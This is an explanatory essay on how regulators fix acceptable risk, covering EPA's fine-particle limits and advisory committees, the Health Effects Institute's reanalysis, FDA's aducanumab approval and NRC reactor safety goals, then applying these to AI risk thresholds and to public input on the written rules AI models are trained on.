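Governments chose the 1.5°C limit themselves and asked scientists to convert it into tonnes, but Congress defined US air pollution limits only in words. The Clean Air Act requires the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who is appointed by the president, to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress wrote those words in 1970 and did not say how large a margin is adequate. The Administrator must choose the number after hearing from outside scientists, and judges then decide whether the Administrator stayed within the law and gave good enough reasons.

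EPA sets these limits, the National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS), for six common pollutants, as Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) explains. One is particulate matter, which includes fine particles. These are at most 2.5 micrometres across, come from engines, power stations and fires, and travel deep into the lungs. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles, which applies to a three-year average, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9.

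### From the phrase to a number

EPA staff begin with a science assessment, which gathers the research on a pollutant and grades the evidence that it causes each kind of harm. In the 2019 assessment, they rated the link between long-term exposure to fine particles and early death "causal", the top grade. The staff then write a policy assessment, which sets out options based on the findings. In 2022 they judged that the evidence supported considering annual limits below 12 micrograms per cubic meter and as low as 8.

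The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a group of seven outside experts, examines drafts of both documents in public and recommends a limit. The Administrator proposes a limit, takes comments and makes the final decision. The Administrator can overrule the committee but must explain in writing any important departure from its advice. Companies, states and health groups can then challenge the limit in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

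Two Administrators went through this process within four years and chose different limits, according to the D.C. Circuit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). The figures below are in micrograms per cubic metre.

| | 2020 decision | 2024 decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the committee advised | No consensus on whether to keep 12 | Unanimous for a lower limit; a majority wanted 8–10, a minority 10–11 |
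| Which figure from the health studies the Administrator stressed | 13.5, the average of the studies' mean concentrations | 9.3, the lowest mean concentration in the key US studies |
| Annual limit | 12 | 9 |

New research accounts for part of the change. Several studies, including the one with the mean of 9.3, came out too late for the 2020 review, and some controlled better for other causes of death. But the Administrators also summarized the studies differently. Andrew Wheeler, who decided in 2020, stressed the uncertainties and looked at the studies as a group. Michael Regan, who decided in 2024, wanted a limit below the lowest average at which a key study had found harm. Neither method is a mistake, and the choice between them depends on whether an official worries more about regulating too much or too little.

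The choice between 9 and 11 also depends on whom the limit should protect. Health studies typically compare death rates with average pollution across an area, while EPA enforces the limit at the monitor with the highest reading, so the average resident usually breathes cleaner air than the limit allows. EPA staff calculated that a limit 15–18% above a study's average would generally keep exposures below that average. For the study with an average of 9.3, this gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. Industry groups argued from this calculation that 10 would have been enough. Regan replied in effect that the limit should also protect people who live near the monitor with the highest reading, and that a limit of 9 would keep even their air below 9.3. The court ruled that this was a permissible judgement but noted that the same evidence could have supported other limits.

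The committee's majority had also recommended tightening the separate 24-hour limit from 35 to between 25 and 30, but Regan left it at 35, as the minority preferred.

### Why the Administrator may not consider cost

Researchers have found no concentration of fine particles below which harm disappears, so Regan could not simply set the limit at a level known to be safe. The World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms per cubic meter. Most regulators would weigh the benefit of each further reduction against its cost, but the Clean Air Act does not allow the Administrator to do so.

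The Supreme Court settled this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), which arose from limits on particles and ozone that EPA had set in 1997. A lower court had ruled that EPA lacked a clear principle for choosing one number over another, and that on EPA's reading of the Act, Congress had in effect handed over its power to make law. The justices disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had told EPA to set limits that protect health, without considering cost. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and concluded that this gave EPA enough guidance. States can consider cost later, when they decide which factories or vehicles to regulate and how quickly.

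A group of economists that included Kenneth Arrow had urged the Court to let EPA consider cost, and their argument is hard to dismiss. If every reduction does some good, concern for health alone cannot explain stopping at 9 instead of 5, so an Administrator who stops at 9 must have some other reason, and may not be free to state it. Justice Stephen Breyer partly answered this in a separate opinion. He wrote that the Act does not require EPA to remove every risk, however slight, so an Administrator can consider which risks people ordinarily tolerate. This gives an Administrator some reason to stop above zero, but not at any particular number.

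Excluding costs does help the public hold EPA to a health standard that does not weaken when compliance becomes expensive. EPA still calculates costs and benefits for other purposes. For the 2024 limit, it estimated costs of about $590 million in 2032 and net benefits of up to $46 billion, so a cost test would probably have favoured a tighter limit anyway.

### A limit that its own agency opposes

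EPA at first defended the new limit in court. In November 2025, under President Trump, it changed sides and asked the judges to strike the limit down. It agreed with industry that before changing the limit, Regan should have considered costs and completed the "thorough review" that the Act requires every five years. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments, holding that *Whitman* still bars EPA from considering cost and that an Administrator may revise a limit between the five-yearly reviews without first completing a thorough review.

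EPA had also delayed identifying the areas that exceed the limit, a step that requires states to act. In July a federal court in California ordered it to identify them by 6 February 2027, according to the American Lung Association (2026). In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government filed a brief supporting them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the groups, lists its petition as pending. The limit of 9 remains in force.

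The ruling may also help those who lost. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA, which wanted to reconsider the limit, now knows it can do so without a thorough review. It would still have to justify a looser limit on health grounds and explain why it disagreed with the evidence Regan relied on, so the composition of the advisory committee matters a great deal.

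### Replacing the advisers

For most of its history the committee worked with larger panels of specialists in each pollutant. In October 2018 Wheeler, then acting Administrator, disbanded the panel on particles in the middle of a review. The following spring the committee told EPA that it lacked some of the necessary expertise and asked the agency to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. Wheeler appointed a pool of consultants instead. In October 2019 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted a meeting of the dismissed specialists, who recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10.

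A majority of the official committee recommended exactly that range in 2022. Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the committee by then, had belonged to the independent panel, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The D.C. Circuit noted better evidence that the research itself had changed minds. One of the two people who served on the committee for both reviews had supported keeping the limit at 12 but later judged it inadequate.

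Between those reviews, President Biden's EPA dismissed every member of the committee and of the Science Advisory Board, which advises EPA more widely. This effectively removed Trump's appointees, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Biden Administration Issues Executive Order on Wide Range of Environmental Issues* (2021). On 28 January 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, acting Administrator James Payne also dismissed every member of both bodies, as Reilly (2025) reported in *EPA fires science advisers*. Some had two or three years left to serve, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*. EPA said it wanted to reverse the "politicization" of the committees under Biden. But officials gave virtually no written explanation inside the agency, as Reilly (2025) found in *‘Do what y’all need to do’*.

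The seats stayed empty for more than a year. Administrator Lee Zeldin filled them in March 2026, and EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the new members' affiliations. The chair, the risk consultant Tony Cox, had led the committee during Trump's first term. Two members work for state environmental agencies, one for a steelmaker and one for a manufacturer of carbon black, a fine powder used in tyres. The statistician Stanley Young and an eye doctor, Brian Joondeph, hold the other seats. By law the committee must include a physician, and for 50 years that seat had gone to lung doctors, heart doctors and others who had studied air pollution, according to Joselow (2026), a reporter at the *New York Times*.

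None of the seven is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee and many were nominated, as Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*. Zeldin did appoint academics to the EPA's Science Advisory Board, where Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counted 21 among the 37 new members.

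EPA defended its choices partly by saying that states, which have to carry out the limits, deserved a stronger voice. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* praised Cox and Young, who both have ties to the association, and called Biden's earlier removal of Young from the Science Advisory Board a move "of little precedent and dubious legality". The committee's main job is to judge research on health, and it now has fewer members who do that research, although state officials and industry scientists can know things about monitors and factories that professors do not.

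The dismissals also led former members to form a competing group in July 2026, under the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Network, an association of former EPA staff. Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, reported that the group would perform the same functions as the official committee, which held its first public meeting that month. A future Administrator could therefore receive two sets of scientific advice on the same pollutant, each from people the other side considers partisan.

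Courts may also start to discount the official advice. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) argues that repeated overhauls could make judges question the committee's objectivity. The lawyer who wrote it had previously called consistency with the committee's recommendations both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive in court. The worry is reasonable, because the committee's agreement is much weaker evidence that an Administrator is right when that Administrator has picked every member. In June 2026, judges still counted the earlier committee's unanimity in favour of the limit of 9.

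### An institute that both sides pay for

The committee reviews research but does not carry it out, and in the late 1970s EPA and the vehicle makers did not trust each other's research. Guston and colleagues trace the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act. It required EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required the makers to prove that theirs did not. This was a heavy burden for the companies, and EPA would have had little reason to believe their results. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's office for vehicle pollution, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent institute, which opened in 1980.

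EPA and the industry each contributed about $3 million a year. They approved the board's members, but the board then ran the institute without them. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor fired for pursuing President Nixon over Watergate, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. It would have been hard for a company to portray such a board as a tool of EPA, or for an environmental group to call it a front for car makers. HEI comes close to Guston's definition of a boundary organization because it was separately accountable to two sponsors that wanted different things.

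HEI also separates the people who commission research from those who judge it. Its research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, then chooses the studies and investigators and oversees the work, with regular audits. A separate review committee examines each finished study and commissions outside reviews. HEI publishes this committee's critique together with the investigators' report. It does not recommend pollution limits.

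This arrangement did more to make HEI's research credible than to make it relevant. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. HEI's response included reanalyzing other people's data, which soon put it in the middle of the dispute over fine particles.

### Checking two disputed studies

When EPA set the first limits on fine particles in 1997, it relied heavily on two studies. Harvard's Six Cities Study had followed adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study had tracked deaths among a much larger group of volunteers for about seven years. Both found higher death rates in more polluted places after adjusting for smoking and other personal risks.

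Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard then asked HEI to arrange an independent check, and the American Cancer Society also agreed to open its records. HEI's expert panel ran a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa who had taken no part in either study. A different HEI panel reviewed the team's work. Critics had no strong reason to distrust the team that examined the files, and the participants kept their privacy. An outside examiner could inspect an AI company's confidential test results in a similar way.

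Krewski and colleagues published the results in 2000 as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*. They compared random samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then repeated the calculations. They found coding errors, some of which had excluded eligible people, but correcting them barely changed the findings.

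| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the fine-particle analysis | 8,111 | about 295,000 |
| Places | 6 cities | 50 metropolitan areas |
| Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted place, in micrograms per cubic metre | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Extra deaths in the most polluted place, original study | 26% | 17% |
| Extra deaths in the most polluted place, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

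The studies' results are less similar than they look in the table, because the difference in pollution was not the same size in each study. When rescaled to a difference of 10 micrograms, the original results imply a death rate about 13% higher in the Six Cities Study and 7% higher in the American Cancer Society study. By the smaller estimate, reducing a city's average from 12 to 9 micrograms would lower its death rate by about 2%, if the same relationship holds in air that clean.

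The team's second task was to test whether other analyses would eliminate the association. It used other statistical models, added details about the participants' jobs, and checked whether features of the cities, such as income, unemployment and climate, could account for the deaths. The association persisted in nearly all of these tests. However, the extra risk was greatest among people with the least education, and the team could not determine why from the data. In the American Cancer Society study, the association with fine particles also became considerably weaker when the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning coal. Some of the harm the study attributed to particles might therefore come from the gas, or from something else that accompanies both.

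### Who accepted the result and who did not

The reanalysis largely ended the argument over whether the original researchers had handled their data honestly and competently. EPA relied on it in later reviews. The vehicle industry could not easily call it biased, having paid half of HEI's costs. HEI had also published the awkward finding about sulphur dioxide, which gave sceptics a reason to believe that it was not protecting EPA. Industry opponents turned to other questions, such as which particles cause the harm and how low the limit should be.

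Some politicians still wanted to see the data themselves. In 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the House science committee, subpoenaed EPA for the data behind both studies. In January 2021 EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data outsiders could not check, but a federal court struck it down within weeks. HEI's solution depends on people trusting a small group that has seen the records, so it does little for those who insist on seeing the records themselves.

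Other objections were scientific. In 2017 James Enstrom, an epidemiologist, analysed early data from the American Cancer Society's volunteers and reported no association between fine particles and deaths. Krewski and members of the original team replied that Enstrom had used less complete pollution data and controlled poorly for other causes of death. Tony Cox and Stanley Young, now on the official advisory committee, have both disputed that such studies show that particles cause deaths.

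That last objection had some force in 2000, because reanalysing the same records cannot rule out a cause that nobody recorded, but it has less now. HEI later paid for very large studies in the United States, Canada and Europe, which found higher death rates even in places that already met the limits of the time. In his 2024 decision, Regan also cited research on whether health had improved after pollution fell, which is a more direct test of cause and effect.

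HEI's recent reports describe much the same funding as in 1980: EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry typically provide balanced core support, and other public and private bodies fund particular projects. Equal shares are a good safeguard while the sponsors want different answers, because each will probably object if the other pressures the institute. On fine particles, EPA and much of American industry have been on the same side since November 2025. If both sponsors would welcome weaker evidence of harm, equal funding offers little protection, and HEI's credibility depends much more on its board and its review committee.

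## Drug approval and nuclear safety goals: two ways to fix acceptable risk

The United States has a single federal limit for fine particles in the air, but no equivalent for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell there, has never set a limit on how many deaths a drug may cause. It weighs each drug's harms against its benefits, and will approve a chemotherapy with side effects that would rule out a headache pill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, took nearly the opposite approach in 1986, when it published goals for how much risk a reactor may add to the lives of people nearby. Proposals for limiting the dangers of AI models draw on both approaches.

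### How FDA judges a drug

Congress requires a company to show that its drug is safe and to provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Every drug can hurt someone, so FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments patients have, how much the drug helped in trials, and whether warnings or monitoring could reduce its risks. Reviewers record the evidence, uncertainties and conclusions for each factor, but they have no formula for combining them. They can accept more doubt about a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment than about a new drug for high blood pressure, which already has many treatments.

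For difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee and writes the questions. The members hear from the company, FDA staff and the public, then usually vote publicly. Their advice does not bind the agency. If a drug contains a new active ingredient, the law requires the FDA either to consult a committee before approval or to explain in writing why it did not.

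The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021*, Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's decisions matched 88% of the votes. But it was much more likely to overrule a "no" than a "yes", approving about a third of the new drugs that committees voted against and 97% of those they favoured.

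### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, was one of the drugs FDA approved after its advisers voted "no". It clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Many researchers believe amyloid drives the disease, but earlier drugs aimed at it had not helped patients. Biogen ran two identical trials with about 3,300 people in total and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. Seven months later it announced that one trial had succeeded when more data were included. Patients on the high dose in that trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of people who took the high dose, though most of those with swelling had no symptoms.

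On 6 November 2020, the FDA took the evidence to its committee on neurological drugs. The head of the FDA's neuroscience office spoke favourably about the successful trial, while the agency's own statistician argued that the evidence was inadequate. The committee voted on four questions, which are shortened here.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the successful trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
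| Does a small early trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given everything, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021, on grounds it had not presented to the committee. Under accelerated approval, the agency can accept an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaques. The previous November, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

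Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, the Harvard researcher Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, which removed most of the drug's market. That December, two committees of the House of Representatives that had investigated the approval reported that the process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in one year, and criticized the two for jointly writing the advisory committee's briefing document. FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after a three-week review. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug, and it ended the confirmatory trial before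 it produced a result.

FDA's decision to rely on amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and in 2023 a committee voted 6–0 that the trial confirmed a benefit. But gantenerumab, which also clears amyloid, had failed the year before, so clearing amyloid does not reliably help patients. Lecanemab's success also came after FDA's decision, so it cannot justify that decision.

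Part of the dispute was about values, because somebody had to decide how much doubt to accept when patients are losing their mental abilities and have few treatments. FDA could have told the committee that it was considering amyloid as a surrogate and asked whether the likely benefit was worth the risk of brain swelling. Instead, the members voted on whether Biogen had shown that the drug worked, and FDA then approved it under a standard that did not require Biogen to show this.

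FDA has since moved further away from such votes. The number of committee meetings on drugs had already fallen from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug centre, told KFF Health News that the agency "would like to get away" from having committees vote on individual drugs. He left that November. FDA had meanwhile begun to publish its letters rejecting drugs, which give outsiders some of its reasoning, but only after the decision.

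FDA still convened some formal committees in 2025, including one that voted 10–1 against a drug combination for post-traumatic stress disorder. It also assembled "expert panels" that discussed topics like antidepressants in pregnancy without voting, and it cited one of these panels in November when it moved to drop its strongest warnings from menopause hormones. Officials have more freedom to choose the members of these panels than of a formal committee, so a panel's agreement is weaker evidence. In 2026 the law still requires FDA to consult a committee on any new drug, but FDA can skip the vote if it explains why in writing.

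Officials can also replace a committee's members. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the separate panel that advises the government on who should get which vaccines, much as EPA's leaders had removed the agency's air pollution advisers.

### From "no significant additional risk" to a design target

The NRC's predecessor also licensed reactors case by case, relying largely on staff judgement and broad qualitative rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). Congress had asked for "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 without defining it. According to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), regulators required cautious designs and several layers of protection but did not state how much risk remained. Until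 1975 they had no method for calculating it.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of outside experts, offered a first draft in 1980. The draft described choosing the criteria as a mainly social and political task, separate from the technical work of estimating risk. For each kind of risk, the committee proposed a numerical goal for plants and a higher level that would be unacceptable. Pollution from a coal plant that generates 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the committee suggested a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power and a ceiling of 10.

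They also wanted one large disaster to count for more than many small accidents that together caused the same number of early deaths. Their method raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC did not keep this weighting.

The NRC held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, took public comments, and tested a draft for two years. Its commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted the final policy in August 1986. One of its two goals is that a nuclear plant should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on any individual. The other is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

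The commissioners made the goals measurable by setting limits relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby person's existing risk of sudden accidental death. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying of cancer. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, gives the figures needed to turn these limits into a design target.

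| | Sudden death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Within 1 mile of the plant | Within 10 miles |
| Existing risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Maximum addition at 0.1% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance that a severe accident kills a given person nearby | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Accident frequency that would reach the maximum | 1 in 60,000 per year | 1 in 2,000 per year |
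| Design target | Large, early release of radioactive material: below 1 in 100,000 per year | Core damage: below 1 in 10,000 per year |

For cancer, the calculation is 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. Dividing this by 0.004 gives 0.0005, or one accident in 2,000 years. The target of one accident in 10,000 years is five times stricter. Engineers can work with this target because it refers to the reactor rather than the health of people nearby.

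The derivation was less tidy than the table suggests. In 1980, the advisers had already proposed one in 10,000 for a large-scale fuel melt. An industry group had proposed the same figure for serious core damage, reasoning that the country should not see another accident like Three Mile Island more than about once in several decades. NRC analysts later used the estimated consequences of an accident at the Surry plant in Virginia to show that the target was compatible with the health goals. With 100 reactors exactly at the target, the United States would expect one damaged core a century.

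The commissioners could not have derived the 0.1% from measurements. Many people in the industry wanted 1%, which would have permitted ten times the risk. The commissioners justified 0.1% by saying that people living near a plant would then have no special reason for concern, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

The distance over which to average the cancer risk was also a judgement. The draft used 50 miles, although most people within that distance would receive little radiation, and the final policy used 10 miles. The average still does not depend on how many people live in the area, so a plant beside a city and one in a desert can score the same, even though the measure supports a goal about the risk to society.

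### Who can use the goals, and who can change them

In 1987 the advisers recommended that NRC staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and the commissioners agreed. A plant does not have to meet these public goals to get a licence, and the commissioners still decide plant by plant whether protection is "adequate". The goals also help to limit what staff can demand of existing plants. Before requiring an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC first checks whether it would substantially reduce the risk of core damage, and only then compares its costs and benefits.

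The commissioners have often overruled their advisers. In 1990 they declined to require new designs to meet a target of one in 100,000 for core damage, although they praised the industry for adopting it voluntarily. In 2001 they rejected a revised policy drafted by their staff, and the 1986 text remains in effect.

The president now has more influence over the agency than that record suggests. In a 2025 executive order, he said the model the NRC uses to estimate harm from radiation lacked a "sound scientific basis". The agency kept the model (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*) but proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC (2026) says existing dose limits for workers and the public would stay. The agency defended the science but gave way on how much a plant must do to reduce doses already below the limits, which is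 a question of value.

### What probabilistic risk assessment leaves out

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to judge whether reactors meet the target, because nobody can run 100 reactors for a century to find out. This method estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the more common failures that could lead to it. Analysts list events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and work out what else would have to go wrong for an accident to happen.

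Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 30 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power once in 75,000 years. Now suppose that in one outage in 500, whatever cut the power also disables both generators, as a flood might. The plant then loses all power about once in 12,500 years, so an analyst who overlooks the flood will underestimate the risk by a factor of six, even if every other number is right. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled almost all the emergency generators.

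In 1987 the advisers acknowledged "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They blamed poor data, incomplete analysis and gaps in the physics, and recommended wide safety margins. They also noted that existing methods mostly assessed a plant's design, not how well people ran it. The commissioners accepted that this was a major uncertainty. They excluded sabotage from the goals because they had no basis for measuring it.

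Staff reported another limit when they tried to define a "large release". The 1986 policy had suggested that such releases should happen less than once in a million years of operation. In 1993, after several years of work, the staff told the commissioners that this instruction could not do what they wanted, because any definition combined with this frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The commissioners let them stop working on the definition.

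Critics have questioned the estimates themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised this to twice as likely. If a recalculation can change a comparison that much, a plant estimated to narrowly meet a target may actually miss it.

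The cores of at least five commercial reactors have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American target. This record gives some reason to doubt estimates far below the target. It does not prove that American estimates are too low, because three of the five reactors melted in one disaster and the one at Chernobyl had a design that the NRC would not have licensed.

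The goals also leave out most of what people feared after Fukushima. Nobody there died of acute radiation exposure, but more than 150,000 people left their homes. NRC staff had noted in 1997 that the policy had no goal for contaminated land, but in 2000 they recommended against a numerical one because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After Fukushima, a majority of the advisers wanted the agency to explore broader changes, but the commissioners sided with the three members who preferred to update the existing guidance.

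Newer research makes the omission more serious. EPRI cites NRC studies in which cores melt more slowly than analysts used to assume, giving people more time to leave. In one of the worst accidents studied at Surry, people within 10 miles would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, far below the 4 in 1,000 in the table. At that risk, a reactor could have a core-damage accident once every 150 years and still meet the cancer goal. A hundred such reactors would have one every 18 months on average. EPRI takes the new results as evidence of wide safety margins, which is correct for deaths. The results also mean that the health goals alone would allow accidents more often than any government could defend, and that preventing them now depends mostly on the core damage target.

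### Whether AI has the evidence for either method

Developers test what a model can do because they cannot directly measure the harm it will cause. A high score in a virology test is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like the loss of amyloid plaques. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, similarly describes capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. In its pilot study, experts used a model's results on a set of hacking exercises to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario. The FDA can require a company to test whether a surrogate predicts real benefits. Nobody can run that trial for a biological attack, but researchers can test whether a model helps novices do better at laboratory tasks.

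The methods need different evidence, and AI has only some of it.

| | Drugs | Reactors | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How patients on placebo fare | Accident and cancer deaths in national records | Fair for common harms such as fraud; almost none for catastrophes |
| Failure data | Side effects in trials and after sale | Long records for pumps, valves and generators; few melted cores | Plenty of failed tests; few serious incidents, and models change within months |
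| Causal model | Helpful, but a trial can measure the outcome without one | Essential, to link small failures to a large release | Partial; researchers can't reliably predict how a model will behave in new situations or how attackers will adapt |

Even where data on AI failures exist, assessors cannot easily combine them the way a nuclear analyst would. Copies of a model are more likely to fail together than generators are, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one copy will usually defeat those of every copy. Deliberate misuse is also central to AI risk, whereas the nuclear goals exclude sabotage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to search systematically for hazards and trace how each could lead to harm. This should help assessors find risks they would otherwise miss, but it cannot supply the missing data on how often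 failures occur.

Drug approval needs less theory, but the risks it covers differ morally from those of AI. Patients who accept a drug's risks also stand to gain from it, and they can refuse it, whereas someone killed in an attack planned with a chatbot may never have used one. In this respect the public is like the people who live near a reactor, which is a reason for a public body, rather than the developer and its customers, to set the limit.

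In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare risk thresholds, which are numerical limits on risk, with the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled because they refer to what people care about, but are harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They add that regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk. EU rules already expect developers of the most capable models to state their own criteria for it.

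*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests how hard the evaluation would be. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

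If a parliament copied the nuclear rule and let AI add at most 0.1% to the existing risk, the limit would be 0.0003 percentage points a year. The experts estimate an increase of 1.2 points, which is 4,000 times that limit, and even with the safeguards the remaining 0.1 points is more than 300 times the limit. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would still leave both figures above the limit, so a rough estimate can sometimes be enough.

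The 0.3% baseline is the weak point. The NRC could count accidental deaths, but epidemics of this kind are so rare that their baseline risk is a matter of expert opinion. The median expert also expected that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but testing for the same study suggested that one model already had. If the experts misjudged what models can do today, their estimates of the consequences may also be badly wrong.

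Opponents of numerical limits worry about false precision and about companies adjusting their assumptions until a model passes. The two Tennessee plants show that this worry is justified. But a developer that avoids numbers still accepts some level of risk when it releases a model, and outsiders can't tell what that level is. If the level is stated as a number, a parliament can at least reject it.

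The NRC's use of its safety goals suggests a workable division for AI. For failures that testers can count, such as harmful answers to a known type of request, a regulator could set a numerical limit now and make each model meet it. For catastrophes, it could publish a tolerable level of risk and use that level to judge whether the rules for the whole industry are strict enough. Specialists would decide on individual models from capability tests and other evidence. They should ask outside advisers about the grounds for a decision before choosing them, which the FDA failed to do with aducanumab.

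## Public input to the written rules that AI models are trained on

AI companies write down how they want their chatbots to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both contain many value judgements, for example about how a chatbot should discuss politics or respond to a user who wants to break the law. No legislature or regulator wrote either document. Since 2023 both companies have asked samples of the public what the rules should be, and Meta has held forums on similar questions.

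### How a written rule reaches a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave in particular ways. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. With this method, the model's values come from thousands of separate choices that nobody wrote down as rules.

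In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those choices with written principles. The main steps are:

- Staff write each principle as an instruction for choosing between answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
- The model writes two answers to the same prompt, which is often one meant to provoke a harmful answer.
- A model compares the answers against a principle and picks the better one. Repeating this many times produces a large set of ratings.
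- Developers use the ratings to train the model towards the kind of answer that was picked.

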